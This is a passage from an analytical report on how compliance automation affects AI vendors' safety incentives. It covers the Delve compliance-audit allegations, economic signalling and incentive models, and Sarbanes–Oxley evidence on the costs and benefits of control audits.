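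DeepDelver's account also shows how a client can go along with it. The company knowingly adopted untrue policies because it had no time to rewrite them. When prospective customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's tool filled in answers listing safeguards that didn't exist, and the company didn't correct them. It lost several deals when buyers asked for proof. The price should have been a warning. Delve first quoted $15,000, then lowered its price to $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test (an attack on the system by hired experts). Even if the whole fee had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour and left nothing for either audit. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan.

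### How Delve and others responded

After the December email, Kaushik wrote to Delve's clients that the claims were false and that their reports were valid, though he admitted that human error had exposed the document. After the Substack post, Delve said it had "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance (2026), and that independent auditors issue the final certifications. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the company described the pre-filled evidence as standard templates and said customers could choose their own auditors.

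On 28 March DeepDelver published a second post, which drew on data, screenshots and videos from a whistleblower, according to DevelopmentCorporate, an advisory firm. By early April Delve had changed its tone, promising to drop substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by UDLAP, a Mexican university, but he did not concede fraud.

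Some customers and investors distanced themselves from Delve before any verdict. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, announced that it would get certified again through Vanta and find its own auditor, according to Simplify's *Delve Technologies*. Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Kocalar said the two had "parted ways", but *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by Captain Compliance, a partner of Delve's competitor Drata, quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's head said it had asked Delve to leave. Insight Partners, which led the 2025 funding round, deleted posts and later restored one, according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*.

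No court is known to have ruled on the allegations. The closest thing to a lawsuit over them concerns a data breach at Mercor, an AI company. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* links the breach to Delve, but that link is unconfirmed, and a breach would not show that an audit was fake. Delve's clients may face more legal risk than Delve. IANS, a security research firm, warns that companies that relied on flawed reports could be liable under American health-privacy law and European data protection law.

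The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which maintains the SOC 2 criteria, has tightened its checks without naming Delve. Accounting firms inspect each other's work in a process called peer review, but a reviewer who opens one SOC 2 file can't see that it matches hundreds of others. Under the new approach, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers may compare about five SOC 2 files from a firm whose timelines look unreasonable. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not tailor its work to each client, the audits fail to meet professional standards. AICPA staff planned to start contacting review teams about such cases on 1 June 2026. The concern predates DeepDelver, since the journal had warned in February about promises of "fast and easy" reports.

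The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. Its draft of the main criteria is open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it published a second draft, on how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). DeepDelver found the copied sentence in the part of the report that contains this description.

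### When the platform recommends the auditor

An audited firm that chooses and pays its own auditor already has some influence over the result. A platform that recommends auditors adds to the pressure on them. Suppose an audit firm issues 300 reports a year and 270 of the clients come through one platform. Refusing one of those 270 a clean report risks the other 269 fees as well as that client's, because the platform advertises speed and can send its customers to a more accommodating auditor. This pressure exists even if nobody asks for a favourable opinion, because the auditor can see which firms keep getting referrals.

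DeepDelver alleges that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went to one of two audit firms, and that Delve told clients nobody had ever failed an audit. Delve disputes that it steered customers. The accounting firm Boulay, in *Delve Allegations Raise Concerns for Automated Compliance*, argues that platforms should not choose the auditor, and points out that it does not depend on them for leads. Boulay sells audits, so this is partly advertising, but auditors who depend on a platform for leads do have an incentive to please it. According to KSM, another accounting firm, earlier AICPA guidance dealt with a narrower conflict, in which an accounting firm helps its client set up monitoring software.

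The buyer would gain the most from a strict auditor but does not choose the auditor. In DeepDelver's experience, many large customers never opened the report and just ticked a box. Weak proof can still be sold as long as buyers don't examine it. When economists in India changed who chose and paid environmental auditors, the auditors reported more truthfully, so this arrangement can be changed.

A platform that sells trust does have a lot to lose from a scandal, and Delve lost customers within weeks of the first post. But the case came to light through a leaked spreadsheet, after hundreds of companies had gone through the process. IANS suggests picking five to ten controls at random and seeing whether current evidence exists, a check that doesn't depend on a leak. It takes a few hours, and a buyer could ask a vendor to do it during a call.

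### Evidence that buyers can check themselves

Automation could also make evidence harder to fake. If buyers received continuously updated, machine-readable check results directly, an auditor's stock phrases would matter much less. FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, is trying this. Under its 20x programme, announced in March 2025, providers must show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", largely through automated checks and machine-readable results instead of long written descriptions. An independent assessor still reviews how each provider does its checks.

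FedRAMP began with a pilot for low-risk services, approved the first of them in 2025 and then opened a second pilot for services that handle more sensitive data. The clearest gain so far is speed, since approval under the older process often took a year or more. The approvals show that the government can work with this kind of evidence, but not that the approved services suffer fewer breaches. The arrangement removes one of the weaknesses in the Delve case, because the government, as the buyer, sets the indicators and sees the results. The scanner's problem remains, because a check that misreads a setting can send the buyer the same false pass every day.

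AI systems are a harder case because much of their risk comes from how they behave, not from their settings. Bandara and colleagues propose an agent that finds unregistered AI systems by reading operating logs and continuously collects evidence on them. This could fix the inventory problem, although the paper describes a concept and some of its authors work for companies in the field. To protect privacy, the design excludes the text of users' prompts, so it can confirm that someone evaluated an AI system's answers but not whether the answers were good. The firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could use such a platform to show every customer, every day, that an age-bias test exists and when it last ran. The firm would still have to design the test, run it and fix any problems it found.

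## When does paperwork pay better than safety work?

Automating paperwork frees up a vendor's staff time and money. Whether the vendor puts them into safety depends mostly on what its customers can see and what they will pay for. Economists worked out much of the theory decades ago by thinking about job applicants and schoolteachers, and two papers from 2026 apply similar reasoning to AI vendors. The numbers in these models are illustrative, so they help show the direction of an incentive and what it depends on, but not the size of its effect in real markets.

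### Signalling and the price of a certificate

Suppose buyers can't tell safe AI vendors from unsafe ones and would pay 100 more to a vendor they knew to be safe. A certificate costs a safe vendor 40, since it already tests its product and only needs to write up the results. It costs an unsafe vendor 130, since it would have to do much of the work from scratch. The safe vendor buys the certificate and gains 60. The unsafe vendor would lose 30, so it doesn't buy one, and buyers can rely on the certificate without reading the audit report.

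Then compliance software cuts the costs to 20 and 60.

| | Safe vendor | Unsafe vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the certificate before | 40 | 130 |
| Gain from buying it at a premium of 100 | 60 | −30 |
| Cost after automation | 20 | 60 |
| Gain from buying it at a premium of 100 | 80 | 40 |

Both vendors now buy the certificate, so it no longer distinguishes them. The software cut both vendors' certificate costs by about the same proportion, and the unsafe vendor's certificate still costs about three times as much as the safe vendor's. But the unsafe vendor's cost fell from 130, which was more than the premium, to 60, which is less.

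Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, set out this mechanism for education. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but employers can't tell which are which. An amount of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold level of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group won't study enough to reach a threshold above 1, while the more productive group will reach any threshold below 2. A threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts applicants perfectly, even though education doesn't make anyone more productive in this example. This works only because education costs the more productive group less.

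In the certificate example, the premium of 100 can't last once buyers discover that unsafe vendors hold certificates too, because they will then pay according to the share of holders that are safe. If 80% of vendors are safe, a certificate that everyone holds is worth 80, and unsafe vendors still profit from buying one. If only 30% are safe, it would be worth 30, which doesn't cover an unsafe vendor's cost of 60. Some unsafe vendors therefore drop out until the premium settles at 60. Out of 100 vendors, 30 safe and 20 unsafe ones are then certified. Buyers still learn something from a certificate, since 60% of certified vendors are safe, compared with 30% of all vendors. But each safe vendor now gains 40 instead of 60, even though its certificate costs half as much as before.

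Unlike Spence's workers, whose productivity is fixed, vendors can become safer, and the same numbers give a rough idea of what they gain by it. Before automation, a safe vendor is 60 better off than an unsafe one, so a vendor would spend up to 60 on becoming safe. Afterwards, the unsafe vendor can buy the certificate too, and being safe only makes it 40 cheaper, so the reward for safety falls by a third even though no vendor cheats.

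Buyers can respond by asking for more certificates. If they want two that cost the same, the unsafe vendor pays 120 and drops out again. The safe vendor pays 40, as it did for one certificate before automation, so the second certificate cancels its whole saving. Bundling makes this response less effective. If each further certificate reuses evidence and costs a quarter as much as the first, as in the earlier example of 800 and 200 hours, the unsafe vendor pays 60 for one, 75 for two and 90 for three. Buyers would have to ask for four, at a cost of 105, to deter it.

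They might also end up asking for certificates that are no longer useful. Spence found that a market can settle into "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Everyone acquires the prerequisite because going without it would lose them more than it costs, so employers learn nothing from it. This can happen even when it costs every applicant the same.

It isn't clear that ISO 42001 certification costs unsafe vendors more than safe ones. Each firm sets its own risk criteria, so a vendor that barely tests its chatbot may conform for about the same cost as a thorough one. If so, the certificate was a weak signal of safety even at full price, and automating the paperwork can't make it much less informative. The argument that cheap certificates ruin a good signal works best for certificates with demanding audits.

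Spence also assumes that employers eventually learn how productive their workers are and adjust what they pay. A company that buys software for ranking job applicants may not discover an age bias for years, so the unsafe vendor could go on earning the full premium. But a vendor that sells to hundreds of companies has a reputation to protect, unlike Spence's applicants, who rarely return to the market, and buyers can ask its other customers.

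### What happened when AI made cover letters cheap

The best evidence that automation can ruin a signal comes from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. It uses a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before such models were widely used, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as a $26 price cut, in a sample where prices ran from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into a proposal were also more likely to complete the job, so employers had good reason to favour tailored proposals.

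Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored proposal fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, workers tended to have spent less effort on the better-tailored ones.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carry no information. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were hardly worse off, because wages fell by 5% and made up for the weaker hires. If certificates work the same way, careful vendors lose most, and buyers may not notice enough of a loss to demand something better.

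Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform to study the introduction of an AI cover-letter tool that only some workers could use. The correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, which are harder to improve with a writing tool.

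The comparison with certificates is imperfect because no one audits a cover letter. It fits best for the parts of compliance that consist of text, such as template policies and answers to security questionnaires. If an auditor checks the records, a certificate stays expensive for a vendor that has done none of the work, however cheap the software is. If the allegations against Delve are true, its clients faced no such check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly argues that, without reliable audits, responsible developers of the most advanced models pay more for safety while less cautious ones make similar claims at lower cost. Economists call this adverse selection, in which buyers can't see quality, so good sellers can't recover what it costs them.

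*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) includes the company that sells the AI software in its model of job applications. Applicants can prove their ability with written work, which AI helps to produce, or with something AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so a slightly better letter no longer proves ability, and a strong applicant may need to write a far better one. The extra effort can exceed what AI saves, so society can be worse off even if employers still identify every strong applicant correctly.

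Work trials help employers identify strong applicants, because strong applicants have their largest advantage there. As long as applicants can do longer trials, a strong one can always stand out by doing a bit more. But longer trials can sometimes leave employers knowing less, because they can make it more profitable for the AI company to design and price its product for weak applicants who want to blend in than for strong ones who want to be recognised.

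Vaccari's paper is about applicants, and this last result holds only under some conditions. But a compliance platform also chooses which customers to design for, and in the earlier example the firm that did the least safety work saved the largest share of its hours. The nearest equivalent of a work trial would be for the vendor to run its ranking software on applications the buyer supplies, while the buyer watches.

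### Divided attention

Certificates can affect safety even if they signal nothing new to buyers, because preparing them takes up the time of the people who would do the safety work. Suppose one team has a total of 1,000 hours a year to prepare certificates and test the firm's AI.

| | Hours per certificate | Certificates | Hours left for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 500 | 1 | 500 |
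| After, if buyers still want one | 250 | 1 | 750 |
| After, if buyers want two | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| After, if buyers want three | 250 | 3 | 250 |

When the cost of a certificate halves, the team loses safety time only if buyers more than double the number they ask for. This is plausible, since vendors such as Aventra and Suprema already advertise three certificates, and buyers may come to expect that many if competitors can match them cheaply. But for many firms the number will go from one to two, or from two to three, and the team will have at least as much time for safety work as before.

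The table also assumes that the team spends every hour it saves on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why it might not. They study people who do several tasks, only some of which an employer or customer can measure. A reward for one task makes people work harder, but it also changes how they divide their time. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which opponents expected would lead teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing.

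Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how large the reward should be. When the measured task can be measured exactly and the other can't be measured at all, their formula simplifies to

best reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the customer of a little more work on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as people do more of it, and C₁₂ is how quickly it becomes more burdensome as they do more of the measured task. C₁₂ is positive if the tasks compete for time and negative if doing one makes the other easier.

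Suppose paperwork is worth 2 to the customer and safety testing is worth 3. If the two don't affect each other, the best reward for paperwork is 2. If they compete strongly, so that the ratio measuring how much they compete is 0.8, the best reward is −0.4, and the customer would do better not to reward paperwork at all. If paperwork makes testing easier and the ratio is −0.5, the best reward is 3.5, more than the paperwork itself is worth. So whether the theory predicts that certificates crowd out safety work depends on the kind of paperwork. Event logs, for example, are also useful to the testers, while rewriting the same access policy for a third standard only takes time.

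The formula assumes that people do some unmeasured work without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, since workers may enjoy a job up to a point and need incentives only beyond it. Many engineers would test their own models even if no customer asked, but a strong reward for certificates can draw them away from that work.

In one of their results, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract pays a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality. The equivalent for AI would be for buyers to stop rewarding certificates until they can judge safety. A single buyer can't bring that about, because if one customer drops its demand for ISO 42001, the vendor still needs the certificate for the others.

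A vendor could protect its safety testing by leaving certificates to its compliance staff and giving its testers a separate budget. This follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. With this split, demand for certificates wouldn't reduce testing time, but cheaper certificates wouldn't increase it either unless a manager moved the savings to testing. A company of ten can't easily split the work like this, so small firms probably lose the most from additional certificates and gain the most from cheaper ones.

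Assuming a fixed 1,000 hours is reasonable over one year but not over five, because a firm can hire more staff. The hours are also less interchangeable than in the table, since an employee who has spent years collecting screenshots may not know how to design a test for age bias. The record of compliance technology in finance offers some evidence of where firms put the time they save.

### When enforcement depends on evidence

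*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor and the company that buys from it. The vendor in the model has no fixed budget, so it can fund safety work whenever that work is profitable, but often it isn't.

The vendor chooses a level of auditability and a level of mitigation. Auditability is how much outsiders can see of the system through documents, test results or access, and mitigation is work that directly lowers the chance of harm. The buyer signs if auditability meets a procurement minimum, then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worth the effort only if the buyer can act on what it finds, such as by claiming compensation or leaving, and this becomes harder as the cost of switching vendors rises. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence, which both auditability and monitoring make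 more likely.

In this model the vendor never goes beyond the floor. More auditability would cost money and make a penalty more likely, and the buyer has already agreed to sign. The vendor then chooses mitigation according to

mitigation = (P / k) × (H + D)

P is the size of the penalty and k is the cost of mitigation. D is the vendor's exposure to independent audits it can't control, and H is its exposure from the floor and the buyer's monitoring. In the paper's worked example, H = 1 − exp(−t − m) / (1 + m), where t is the floor and m is monitoring. Monitoring appears twice because a vendor that mitigates more also gives the buyer less reason to monitor. Mitigation stops rising once it has removed the whole risk.

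Burnat and Davidson's worked example starts from a 60% chance of harm, a floor of 0.2, and a value of 1 for the penalty and each of the costs. The best level of mitigation for society is 0.6, which removes the risk. With a high switching cost of 9 and no independent audits, the vendor mitigates 0.23, so the chance of harm is still 37%. If the switching cost falls to 1, mitigation rises to 0.33. Adding independent audits with an exposure of 1 raises it to 0.60. They call it proxy compliance when a vendor meets the floor exactly and mitigates less than it should.

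The cost of auditability, meaning the cost of producing visible proof, doesn't appear in the mitigation equation. It affects only whether the vendor takes part in the market, which happens when the benefit of winning the customer exceeds the combined cost of proof, mitigation and expected penalties. The rows below compare the equations' solutions for cheaper proof and for other changes. Each row starts from the high switching cost and changes only the factor listed.

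| Change | Mitigation | Chance of harm | Benefit a vendor needs to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 37% | 0.122 |
| Proof costs half as much | 0.23 | 37% | 0.112 |
| Floor rises from 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.41 | 19% | 0.285 |
| Floor rises to 0.5 and proof costs half as much | 0.41 | 19% | 0.223 |
| Switching cost falls from 9 to 1 | 0.33 | 27% | 0.144 |
| Independent audits add an exposure of 0.2 | 0.41 | 19% | 0.179 |
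| Safety work costs half as much | 0.41 | 19% | 0.099 |
| Switching cost falls to 1 and audits add an exposure of 1 | 0.60 | 0% | 0.200 |

Cheaper proof brings in vendors that would gain between 0.112 and 0.122 from a customer and previously stayed out. They mitigate as little as the vendors already there, and no vendor becomes safer or less safe. If software instead halves the cost of the safety work, mitigation rises from 0.23 to 0.41. An AI coding tool that adds access controls to the code, as in Vanta's study, might halve that cost for security, but a tool that only collects the evidence would not.

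Cheap proof can still help safety indirectly by making a higher floor affordable. Raising the floor to 0.5 increases the benefit a vendor needs to stay in the market from 0.122 to 0.285, and some vendors would leave. With proof at half price, the higher floor requires a benefit of only 0.223, so buyers who would have hesitated to demand more from small vendors might do so.

Raising the floor works only if it exposes more of the system. In the model, a floor of 0.5 produces safer AI because it raises the chance that evidence reaches the regulator without any monitoring, from 18% to 39%. If a vendor earns three certificates from the same access reviews and policies, an investigator would find nothing more in its files than if it had earned one. So when buyers require more certificates that vendors can bundle, the floor in this sense may hardly rise.

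Independent audits are the strongest single lever in the model. An exposure of 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the risk at any switching cost, so in the third setting, with an exposure of 1, the lower switching cost makes no difference. The paper also includes mandatory incident reports, which would give the regulator evidence that doesn't come through the vendor, and liability for actual harm, which would not depend on that evidence. In the worked example, an exposure of 0.2 from either would have the same effect as 0.2 from audits. Real rules and contracts supply weaker versions of all four levers.

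Burnat and Davidson warn that an outside audit can become proxy compliance, because the auditor and client may both want to look rigorous. An audit like that adds little to D. In an ordinary ISO 42001 or SOC 2 audit, the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit arguably belongs in the same category as the vendor's own documents.

Several assumptions make the model more pessimistic than reality. In the model, buyers see the vendor's mitigation before they sign and accept any level that meets the floor. This fits a procurement team that ticks a box, but the result would change if a buyer tested the software and rejected it. The model also covers only one vendor and one sale, so the vendor has no reputation to protect. Without enforcement or audits, mitigation in the model falls to zero. ISO 42001 is voluntary and many of its users face little AI enforcement, but plenty of them do some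 testing, so they must have motives that the equation leaves out.

### Buyers who pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026) describes one of those motives in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In this model, a provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, which use it in their products. The example is a group of travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so even without a certificate or inspector, the agency has a reason to make the chatbot safer or to pay the provider to do it.

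Each agency keeps investing until its total safety training, its own plus the useful part of the provider's, reaches a target. In the simplest case,

target = √(b × A / λ)

Here b is the loss that better training could prevent, A measures how much the agency's profit falls when its costs rise, and λ is the price of safety training. If accidents become twice as costly, or training half as expensive, the target rises by 41%. As in Burnat and Davidson's model, cheaper safety work leads to more of it. The target doesn't depend on the cost of proving the safety work to others.

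Competition pushes the agencies to invest more in safety training than would maximize their joint profits. An agency with an unreliable chatbot loses customers to its rivals, which hurts that agency far more than it hurts the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately alike (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each aims for about 53% more safety training than the joint-profit level. This is the best theoretical reason to expect safety spending without any certificate. But more competition doesn't always bring more safety. When the number of agencies grows from two to five, each one sells less and has less to gain from preventing accidents, so its target falls by about 17%.

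The provider is in a weaker position because its safety work benefits every agency at once, but it negotiates a fee with each one separately and gets only part of what the work is worth to them. It may therefore invest too little, even when the agencies together would pay for more. Making the provider legally responsible doesn't necessarily help. If the law only moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody invests more. Additional liability can raise investment if training can prevent most of the accidents that liability covers.

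Tsoy also considers a rule that sets a minimum level of safety. The rule has no effect if the market already exceeds the minimum and raises investment if it doesn't, but a very strict rule can make companies give up using the model. This result assumes perfect enforcement, meaning audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough to matter. A cheap, bundled certificate may not meet those conditions. The analysis also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only mistakes that become rarer with more training.

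A certificate could even weaken the motive that Tsoy describes. Suppose an agency can tell angry customers or a court that it bought a certified product, and this reduces its losses from accidents by 30%. Its safety target then falls by about 16%. It is unclear whether customers and courts would be this forgiving. If they blame the agency just as much, the certificate does not change its incentive.

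Much also depends on who suffers the accident. The travel agency's customer can complain and book elsewhere next time. An older applicant whom the ranking software puts at the bottom of the list isn't a customer of the employer or the vendor, and will probably never find out why nobody called. Unless such applicants sue or a journalist investigates, their loss isn't part of b, and competition between employers gives nobody a reason to prevent it.

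## What does Sarbanes–Oxley show about compliance costs and their benefits?

Sarbanes–Oxley has produced more than twenty years of evidence on what firms pay to prove that their internal controls work, and on whether the proof improves anything. Congress passed the law in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. These controls protect the accuracy of a company's accounts. One common control prevents the employee who enters a supplier's invoice from also approving the payment. The law's system for checking these controls resembles a SOC 2 audit.

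### Section 404 and the $75 million line

Section 404(a) of Sarbanes–Oxley requires the managers of every public company to assess its controls over financial reporting each year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) adds an attestation, in which the company's outside auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion on them. Managers can't call the controls effective if they have a material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable chance of a material error in the accounts.

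Many smaller companies don't need the attestation. Since 2004, it has generally been required of companies whose public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, is $75 million or more. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, kept postponing the requirement for smaller companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly public companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with annual revenue under $100 million, unless their float reaches $700 million.

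Researchers can estimate the effect of the attestation rule by comparing companies just above and just below the $75 million line. A company with a float of $80 million is much like one with $70 million, except that only the larger one needs the attestation, so a difference in their audit fees or accounting errors is probably due to the rule. Comparing all the companies that have an attestation with all those that don't would mostly compare large companies with small ones.

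The method works less well if companies choose which side of the line they are on, and some did. Cunningham, a scholar of corporate governance who wants the rules relaxed, told Congress in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) that companies may buy back shares, raise dividends or borrow instead of issuing shares to stay exempt. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024) used this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors* (2025) reports that companies near the line acted as if crossing it would cost them 1.8% of their market value, or about $132,000 a year. Dharmapala found that companies crowded just below the line between 2003 and 2009 but hardly did so between 2010 and 2015, so comparisons from the later years are more reliable.

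### What the attestation costs

Iliev (2010) was one of the first studies to compare companies on either side of the size threshold for the attestation requirement. It found that small companies subject to the requirement had markedly higher audit costs and lower stock returns than exempt companies of similar size, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), which proposes exempting many more companies.

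The first years were expensive, as expected. Cunningham cites average initial costs of $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones. Yearly costs then fell by 16–31% because some of the work was a one-time expense. This expense corresponds to F, the shared work, in the earlier formula. Regulators also expected the remaining costs to fall as companies and auditors gained experience, starting as early as the second year.

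McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues tested this in *The Costs of Complying with SOX's Internal-Controls Audit Requirement* (2019), using companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. According to their summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, companies with the attestation paid 50% more in audit fees than comparable exempt companies and spent 25% more on overhead. Overhead includes most of the internal cost of compliance, but it also includes many other costs, such as sales staff, so the 25% figure is less certain.

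These gaps did not shrink in the second year, or for several years after that. In 2009 and 2010 the overhead gap was too small to distinguish from zero, and the gap in audit fees narrowed considerably. From 2011 both returned to roughly their early levels.

McCallen and colleagues link this pattern to how closely regulators were watching. Regulators worried that companies had become less attentive to their controls between 2005 and 2009, and from 2010 they pressed auditors to test controls more thoroughly. Much of this pressure came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that Sarbanes–Oxley created to set standards for auditors and inspect their work.

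Closer inspections fit the timing best, although the study did not test that explanation directly. The wording of the rules is a less convincing explanation. The PCAOB replaced its original standard for control audits with a lighter one in 2007, which might account for cheaper audits in 2009, but the lighter standard still applied in 2011, when the gap widened again. The recession may also have lowered costs, since companies under pressure cut overhead and bargain over fees. But it hit companies with and without the attestation, so it could explain the narrower gap only if those with the attestation had more to cut.

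More recent data come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public spending and policy for Congress. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $80,000 in the year before they lost it, partly because some companies ask their auditor to look at the controls in advance. Fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, and by another $47,000 the year after.

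GAO also compared audit fees while allowing for revenue, since growing companies pay more for audits anyway, and found that companies with the attestation paid 19% more. The data are weak because auditors don't bill separately for the attestation, so GAO had to infer its price from total audit fees. GAO also warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies. Some companies face much larger increases. One exempt biotechnology company expected its audit fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs.

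### How the survey evidence fits

Surveys of companies give a calmer picture than the comparison at the line.

| Evidence | Companies | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCallen and colleagues | Float of $25–125 million, with and without the attestation | 2004–2015 | Extra cost persists, apart from a dip in 2009–2010 |
| Alexander and colleagues, survey | Companies subject to Section 404 | About 2007–2008 | Costs fall as companies gain experience |
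| Protiviti, yearly survey | Mixed sizes | 2016–2023 | Internal costs roughly flat |
| GAO | 98 that lost their exemption | 2019–2023 | Fees jump, then level off |

Most of the disagreement arises because the two sources measured different things. McCallen and colleagues estimated the gap between similar small companies, while Protiviti, a consulting firm, asked companies about their total internal spending. If a company pays an extra $200,000 every year, its costs stay flat, but it always spends more than a similar company that doesn't. Protiviti's representatives told GAO that companies had kept costs flat by outsourcing and moving work to cheaper countries, so the amount of work may well have grown.

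The survey by Alexander and colleagues is harder to reconcile, because it found a steady fall in costs. It covers the years just before the dip that McCallen and colleagues found. Companies may have been learning to do the same work for less, or doing less of it. A survey of costs can't show which.

A member of one company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the audit, told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The company had not grown nearly as fast, and the member blamed the PCAOB for the increases. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspection had changed.

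In all the sources, small companies carry the heavier burden relative to their size. In Protiviti's 2023 survey, companies with revenue of $1–10 billion spent $1–1.3 million a year on internal compliance, and those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, spending $1 million takes 0.05% of revenue, while for one with $20 billion, spending $1.8 million takes 0.009%. Large companies can also afford better control systems, which reduce the testing their auditors need to do. Small companies face the same disadvantage with AI certificates.

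### Do attested companies have more accurate accounts?

Researchers can measure the benefit because a company that discovers a material error in its published accounts must announce it and correct the figures. This correction is called a restatement. If the attestation works, companies that have one should restate less often.

McCallen and colleagues found that companies just above the line did not have more reliable accounts than those just below it. This held whether they measured reliability by restatements or by unusual accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can adjust to flatter their profits. They also examined whether the attestation makes the control reports more useful, and found that a reported weakness predicted a later restatement just as well at companies with only a management assessment as at companies with an auditor's opinion.

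A later paper by McCallen and others, which the SEC cites, studied the effects of the 2020 exemption for companies with low revenue. Many of these companies dropped the attestation, but their reported weaknesses and the quality of their accounts did not change significantly compared with companies that kept it. It is still a working paper, but it covers recent audits and companies that gave up an attestation they had previously obtained.

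Other findings suggest that Section 404 had benefits. Iliev found that companies subject to it had lower accruals, a sign that managers were manipulating earnings less. Allen and her co-authors found that mature companies restated less often after the rule took effect, though young ones did not. Comparing only companies near the $75 million threshold can miss a benefit that appears mainly at larger companies, which have more complicated accounts and more layers of management.

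The SEC's own figures show large differences between the groups in reported controls but only small differences in accuracy. The restatement rates in the table exclude newly public companies in the two smaller groups.

| Group | Attestation required? | Controls ineffective, 2021–2024 | Ineffective four years in a row | Major restatements, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float of $700 million or more | Yes | 5.2% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
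| Mid-sized | Yes, with some exceptions | 15.7% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Small or low revenue | No | 41.8% | 24.9% | 5.4% |

Exempt companies were more than twice as likely as mid-sized ones to report ineffective controls, and about six times as likely to report them four years in a row. That fits a finding by Ge, Koester and McVay, as summarised by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, that exempt companies may take longer to fix weak controls. Yet exempt companies restated their accounts only slightly more often. The SEC points out that many of them have little or no revenue, and so have fewer chances to misstate it.

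GAO leans more towards the view that exemptions are risky. It cites data showing that exempt companies made 62% of all restatements in 2023, and an earlier SEC analysis in which newly public companies had the highest restatement rate. In GAO's own sample of 100 restatements, 73% of the exempt companies blamed both ineffective controls and a material weakness, against 59% of the others. But exempt companies are also smaller and younger, and these figures don't separate the effect of the missing attestation from the effects of size and age. The comparison at the exemption threshold is better evidence of the attestation's effect.

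### How much a clean opinion tells investors

Investors might still benefit if the auditor warned them of trouble before a restatement. GAO describes a study by Radu and Zanella (2023) of 106 companies, 53 of which later restated their accounts. Only 34% of those 53 had received an adverse opinion on their controls around the time of the error. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public.

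The result is poor but not worthless, because adverse opinions were much rarer at companies with sound accounts, at about 6%. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 companies have a serious error in their accounts, which is close to the SEC's figure for mid-sized companies. By the study's percentages, auditors would give adverse opinions to 17 of those 50 and to about 54 of the other 950.

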